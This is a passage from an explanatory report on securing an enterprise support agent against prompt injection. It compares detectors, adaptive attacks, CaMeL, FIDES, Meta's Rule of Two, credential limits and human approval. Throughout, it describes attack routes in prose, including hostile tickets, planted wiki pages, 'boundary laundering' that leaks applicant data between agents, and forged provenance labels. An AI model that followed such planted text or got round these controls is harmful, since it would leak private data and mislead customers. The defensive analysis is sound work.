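Permission checks at query time keep genuine text from reaching the wrong person, and they stopped every cross-department leak in Arceo and Narsing's small test. However, the checks can rely on outdated permissions, and they don't block a planted passage on a page that everyone may open.

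### Trained resistance and detectors

Training now makes models resist most published attacks. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), less than 1% of the attacks reused from Gray Swan's public competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But the paper also shows that current models are still vulnerable to injections from a new automated attacker, a group of cooperating AI models that adapt their attacks.

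A company can also put a detector in front of the model, usually a smaller model that reads incoming text and flags likely injections. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes a detector trained to read the user's question and the retrieved text together, because the same sentence can be harmless in a software manual and malicious in a news article. On test data made the same way as its training data, the detector caught 99.4% of malicious examples and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless ones. It took roughly 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per request.

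Even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who review the alarms. If 10 of every 10,000 tickets were hostile, a detector with those rates would catch about 10 of them and raise about 260 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 27 would be real. Rai's detector also missed nearly every attack in a test with PoisonedRAG, which plants passages that contain false facts but no instructions.

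Rai does not claim that the detector withstands adaptive attackers, who revise their text after seeing whether earlier versions worked. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker that could see only its own successes. PIGuard, a purpose-built detector, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive attack success rates of up to 50% against defences that had looked strong. It tested adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable and fixed attacks on 420 cases, so part of the gap between the two success rates comes from the choice of cases.

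Training models to resist attacks has the same weakness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that several trained defences offered "no meaningful security" against adaptive attacks, and explains that training on a fixed set of weak attacks does not generalise. The paper tested models older than today's, but companies should still follow its advice to ask vendors how a defence performed against someone trying to defeat that particular defence.

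Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content required, as in "Deal with this ticket", instead of naming an action. The company could lower the risk fairly easily by having employees make narrower requests, such as asking for a draft answer to the customer's question.

### CaMeL on the support assistant

Architectural defences assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile instructions in a ticket, and they limit the consequences. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. The planner has the tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

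*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that Google DeepMind found in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. DeepMind's system, CaMeL, therefore also tracks where every value came from.

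In CaMeL, the planner writes its whole plan as a short program, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the interpreter tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written by people allows or denies the call based on these tags.

| Step | What happens | What a hostile ticket can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The planner reads the employee's request and writes the program: fetch the ticket, search the wiki, look up the customer, draft a reply, post it | Nothing, because the planner never reads the ticket |
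| Read | The interpreter fetches and tags the ticket, and the quarantined model turns it into a search query | The query, and so which wiki pages come back |
| Look up | The interpreter asks Salesforce for the customer whom Jira recorded as the ticket's author | Nothing, if the policy rejects any name taken from the ticket's text |
| Draft | The quarantined model writes a reply from the ticket, the wiki passages and the record | The wording of the reply |
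| Post | The interpreter checks that the customer may read every source of the reply, then posts it | Nothing about the destination, which the plan fixed |

The check in the last row uses simple set arithmetic. A text that draws on two sources may go only to people who may read both:

readers(reply) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

Staff and all customers may read a public help page, but only staff and the customer concerned may read that customer's contract. A reply based on both may go to staff and to that customer. If the reply also draws on an internal note about an unrepaired fault, only staff may read it, so the interpreter blocks it from being posted to the customer.

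### FIDES on the support assistant

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner decide its next step after each result. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for who may read it and one for whether it is trusted. Anything that draws on both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.

When Jira returns the ticket, FIDES stores the customer's text in a variable. The planner receives the variable's name and any trusted fields, such as the ticket number. It can pass the variable to another tool without processing the text inside.

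When the planner needs to know what the ticket is about, it can ask the quarantined model to pick from a fixed list, such as fault, billing or contract. A hostile ticket could cause the wrong choice, but it could not pass a new instruction to the planner, which sees only a word from the list. The planner can also open the variable that holds the ticket and read the text directly. Its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions after that, such as changing a Salesforce record.

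FIDES can check two rules before a tool call. A consequential action must come from a trusted context, and data may go only to people listed as readers on its label. The company can require either rule or both, depending on the tool.

### What separation costs

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, travel, banking and messaging. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces results that CaMeL's developers reported for two models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run of the released CaMeL software, adapted to the benchmark. Ranges in the table span the worst to the best results across the four areas.

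| System and model | User tasks completed | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | 70% to 99% | 152 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | 41% to 59% | 0 |
| CaMeL, o4-mini at high effort | 63% to 81% | 1 of 963 |
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% to 54% | 0 of 963 |
| CaMeL, adapted run in *SecureClaw* | 30% overall | 0 of 629 |

The security results are similar, but the completion rates vary widely. CaMeL completed 1.4% of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with o4-mini, so the loss in completed tasks depends heavily on how well the planner can write a program in advance. FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks also rose, from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. The rows come from different set-ups, so they can't be used to rank FIDES against CaMeL.

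Costa and colleagues also ran FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and 21 attacks succeeded. The security therefore depended on the checks, because hiding text in variables was not enough. Someone at the company has to write those checks and label the data correctly. Christodorescu and colleagues regard writing such policies for agents as an open research problem.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating planning from reading cannot handle a task whose steps appear only in the untrusted data. For example, a customer who writes "please merge my two accounts and send future invoices to the new one" has put the steps in the ticket. FIDES could offer account merging on its fixed list if a developer had thought to include it. Costa and colleagues left the fixed-list feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so the table does not show how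 well it works.

An attacker can also still influence the content of an answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. In the support assistant, a planted wiki page could produce a confident reply with the wrong refund policy, sent to the right customer by an approved route. FIDES also does not prevent small leaks through the order of the agent's actions. Its designers accepted these leaks because preventing them would rule out too many ordinary tasks.

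### When one protected agent calls another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent queried a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent correctly handled the result as untrusted data, but put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent trusted the whole request because it came from its "user", and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

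The researchers call this boundary laundering and prove that it is a general problem for agents that call one another as tools. They assume that users can ask for any available tool and have one tool's result passed to the next. Under that assumption, if a system has two or more agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change an agent's plan.

One defence gives each message between agents two separate fields, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any message whose instruction field depends on a tool's output. The evaluation ran 949 attacks against each of five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

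| Protection | Average attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate fields between agents | 0.0% |

Every attack that survived in the middle row used boundary laundering. On a second benchmark of professional tasks, separate CaMeL protection lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the two-field repair lowered completion for those two models by less than one further point. A company that already uses CaMeL and adds a second agent therefore has little reason to omit the repair.

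### The Rule of Two on the support assistant

Meta's Agents Rule of Two takes less work for developers to implement because it needs no interpreter or labels. It forbids an unsupervised agent from combining three properties in one session. The support assistant in sending mode has all three, so the company would have to remove one or supervise the assistant.

| Property given up | What the assistant becomes | What the company loses |
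| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy inputs | A tool that works on requests employees write | Employees must read each ticket and restate it |
| Private data | A help desk that answers from public pages | The assistant can't check a contract |
| Changing state or communicating | A tool that drafts replies for people to send | Someone must read every draft with care |

Meta allows an agent to change configurations during a session if the change blocks the path of an attack. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. This works well for research, where the result stays inside the company, but poorly for customer support, where the assistant has to send a reply after reading a private record.

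Starting a new session with an empty context also resets the count, but only if no untrusted text is carried over. If an assistant saves notes from a ticket and reads them the next day, the notes bring the ticket's untrusted content into the new session, as Leong's memory experiments showed.

Meta concedes that the rule fits some popular uses poorly, such as background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. An assistant that answers tickets overnight is one such process. Meta also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

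### Credentials and exits

Narrow credentials limit the damage an attacker can do after manipulating the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, extra rights only for the sub-task that needs them, and a fresh authorisation check on every request. For the support assistant, the ideal credential would open only one customer's record and expire when the ticket closes. Salesforce's hosted connection passes on all of the employee's permissions, so the company would have to enforce the narrower limit in its own host software.

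A narrow credential still permits harmful acts within its scope. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may allow access without establishing which actions someone has authorised. An assistant whose credential covers only one customer could still be misled into deleting that customer's contact details.

Limiting where an agent can send data blocks many of the routes that researchers used to attack Salesforce, Atlassian and Microsoft products. In Meta's example, a travel assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it composed, so a misled assistant cannot leak private data by putting it in an address. The list of approved destinations needs maintenance, as the expired domain in ForcedLeak showed. Even with a well-maintained list, a support assistant must be able to write to whoever opened the ticket, who may be the attacker.

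### Human approval and its limits

People can catch what software misses, but only if they are paying attention. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes confirmation fatigue, in which frequent requests for approval lead people to agree without thinking. Willison recalls that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

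Kolluri and colleagues proposed judging a defence by how many approvals the agent needs. An agent without labels has to ask before every consequential action, while one with labels asks only when an action would break a policy. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent without labels needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES, which uses labels, needed about 19 with a similar completion rate.

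Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. Without human help, it completed 59.1% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent without labels. This changes how to read the earlier completion rates, because those tests compared protected agents that worked alone with unprotected agents that, in a careful company, would have kept stopping for permission.

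Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, the person gives one approval instead of ten. She has to read the email carefully, because approving it makes any instruction hidden in it trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop every malicious action, and did not design a screen to help them do so, leaving that to later work.

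### What the six agencies recommend

CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since removing a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

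The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners organise their advice by stage.

| Stage | Main recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Design | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity; define explicit control flows that limit its planning; separate agents by function |
| Development | Test in a sandbox; filter inputs; keep an approved list of tools and versions; make it possible to roll back to an earlier version |
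| Deployment | Start with little access and extend it in phases; make the agent stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain; isolate high-risk agents |
| Operation | Monitor internal steps as well as inputs and outputs; require approval for high-impact actions; check authority on every request |

The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when a person has to approve an action. They give system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. A strict reading of "outgoing network traffic" would include every reply the support assistant sends, and so would rule out sending mode.

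The agencies also say that agents should have no write access to their own logs, and that a person should review any request to delete logs. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, the system should restrict its permissions automatically. For the support assistant, that means someone must be able to revoke both the Jira token and the employee's Salesforce authorisation at once. The agencies admit that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that long, repetitive logs make it hard to find the entries that matter.

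The guidance recommends filters and a clear ranking of instructions alongside isolation and fixed control flows. It gives no measurements and does not rank its many recommendations, so a small company can't tell from it what to do first. It describes input controls as able only to "partially mitigate" many common risks, which fits the results against adaptive attackers.

The agencies advise organisations to align their agent controls with NIST's Zero Trust Architecture, under which a system verifies each request even when it comes from inside the network. They also cite NIST's frameworks for secure software development and for managing AI risk. None of these documents is specific to agents, and the agencies call the relevant standards immature. A company that follows the frameworks still has to decide which parts of a ticket may influence a Salesforce look-up. NIST has also contributed tests,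 including one in 2025 in which new attacks succeeded far more often than known ones.

### Better models or separation by design

Some developers expect better models, combined with monitoring, to make the remaining risk tolerable. OpenAI takes a similar view, forecasting that the practical risk will keep falling, and recent results support this. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, CaMeL would have prevented no attacks in that test and would have reduced the number of tasks completed on the second benchmark.

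Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero result may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger, adaptive ones. Critics of relying on the model add that averages matter little in security. Willison calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a probabilistic component. They want more robust models, but also fixed checks outside them.

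*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* suggests that attackers might improve as fast as models do, since the most capable models were also the best at working together to write injections. If so, a falling success rate for last year's attacks is little evidence of how well future attacks will work.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) argued that nobody yet knew whether separation systems such as CaMeL would hold against a strong attacker who knew the policy. Such an attacker might succeed without fooling the planner, by forging a provenance label or persuading the person who approves an action. CaMeL's proof does not rule out either attack, because it assumes that the labels are correct and the user is careful.

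The other disagreement is about what people want agents to do. In 2025, eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere proposed designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks (Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). This would severely limit a general assistant. Meta seems to see separation as temporary, since its rule applies only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Meta is also studying whether oversight agents could take over some approvals from people.

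The company doesn't need to wait for the answer to protect customer support. Most tickets follow a few known patterns, so developers can write the plan in advance, and ordinary software can block access to every Salesforce record except the ticket author's, whatever the ticket says. The model still determines the wording of the reply, and the available defences for that are a better model and an attentive reader.
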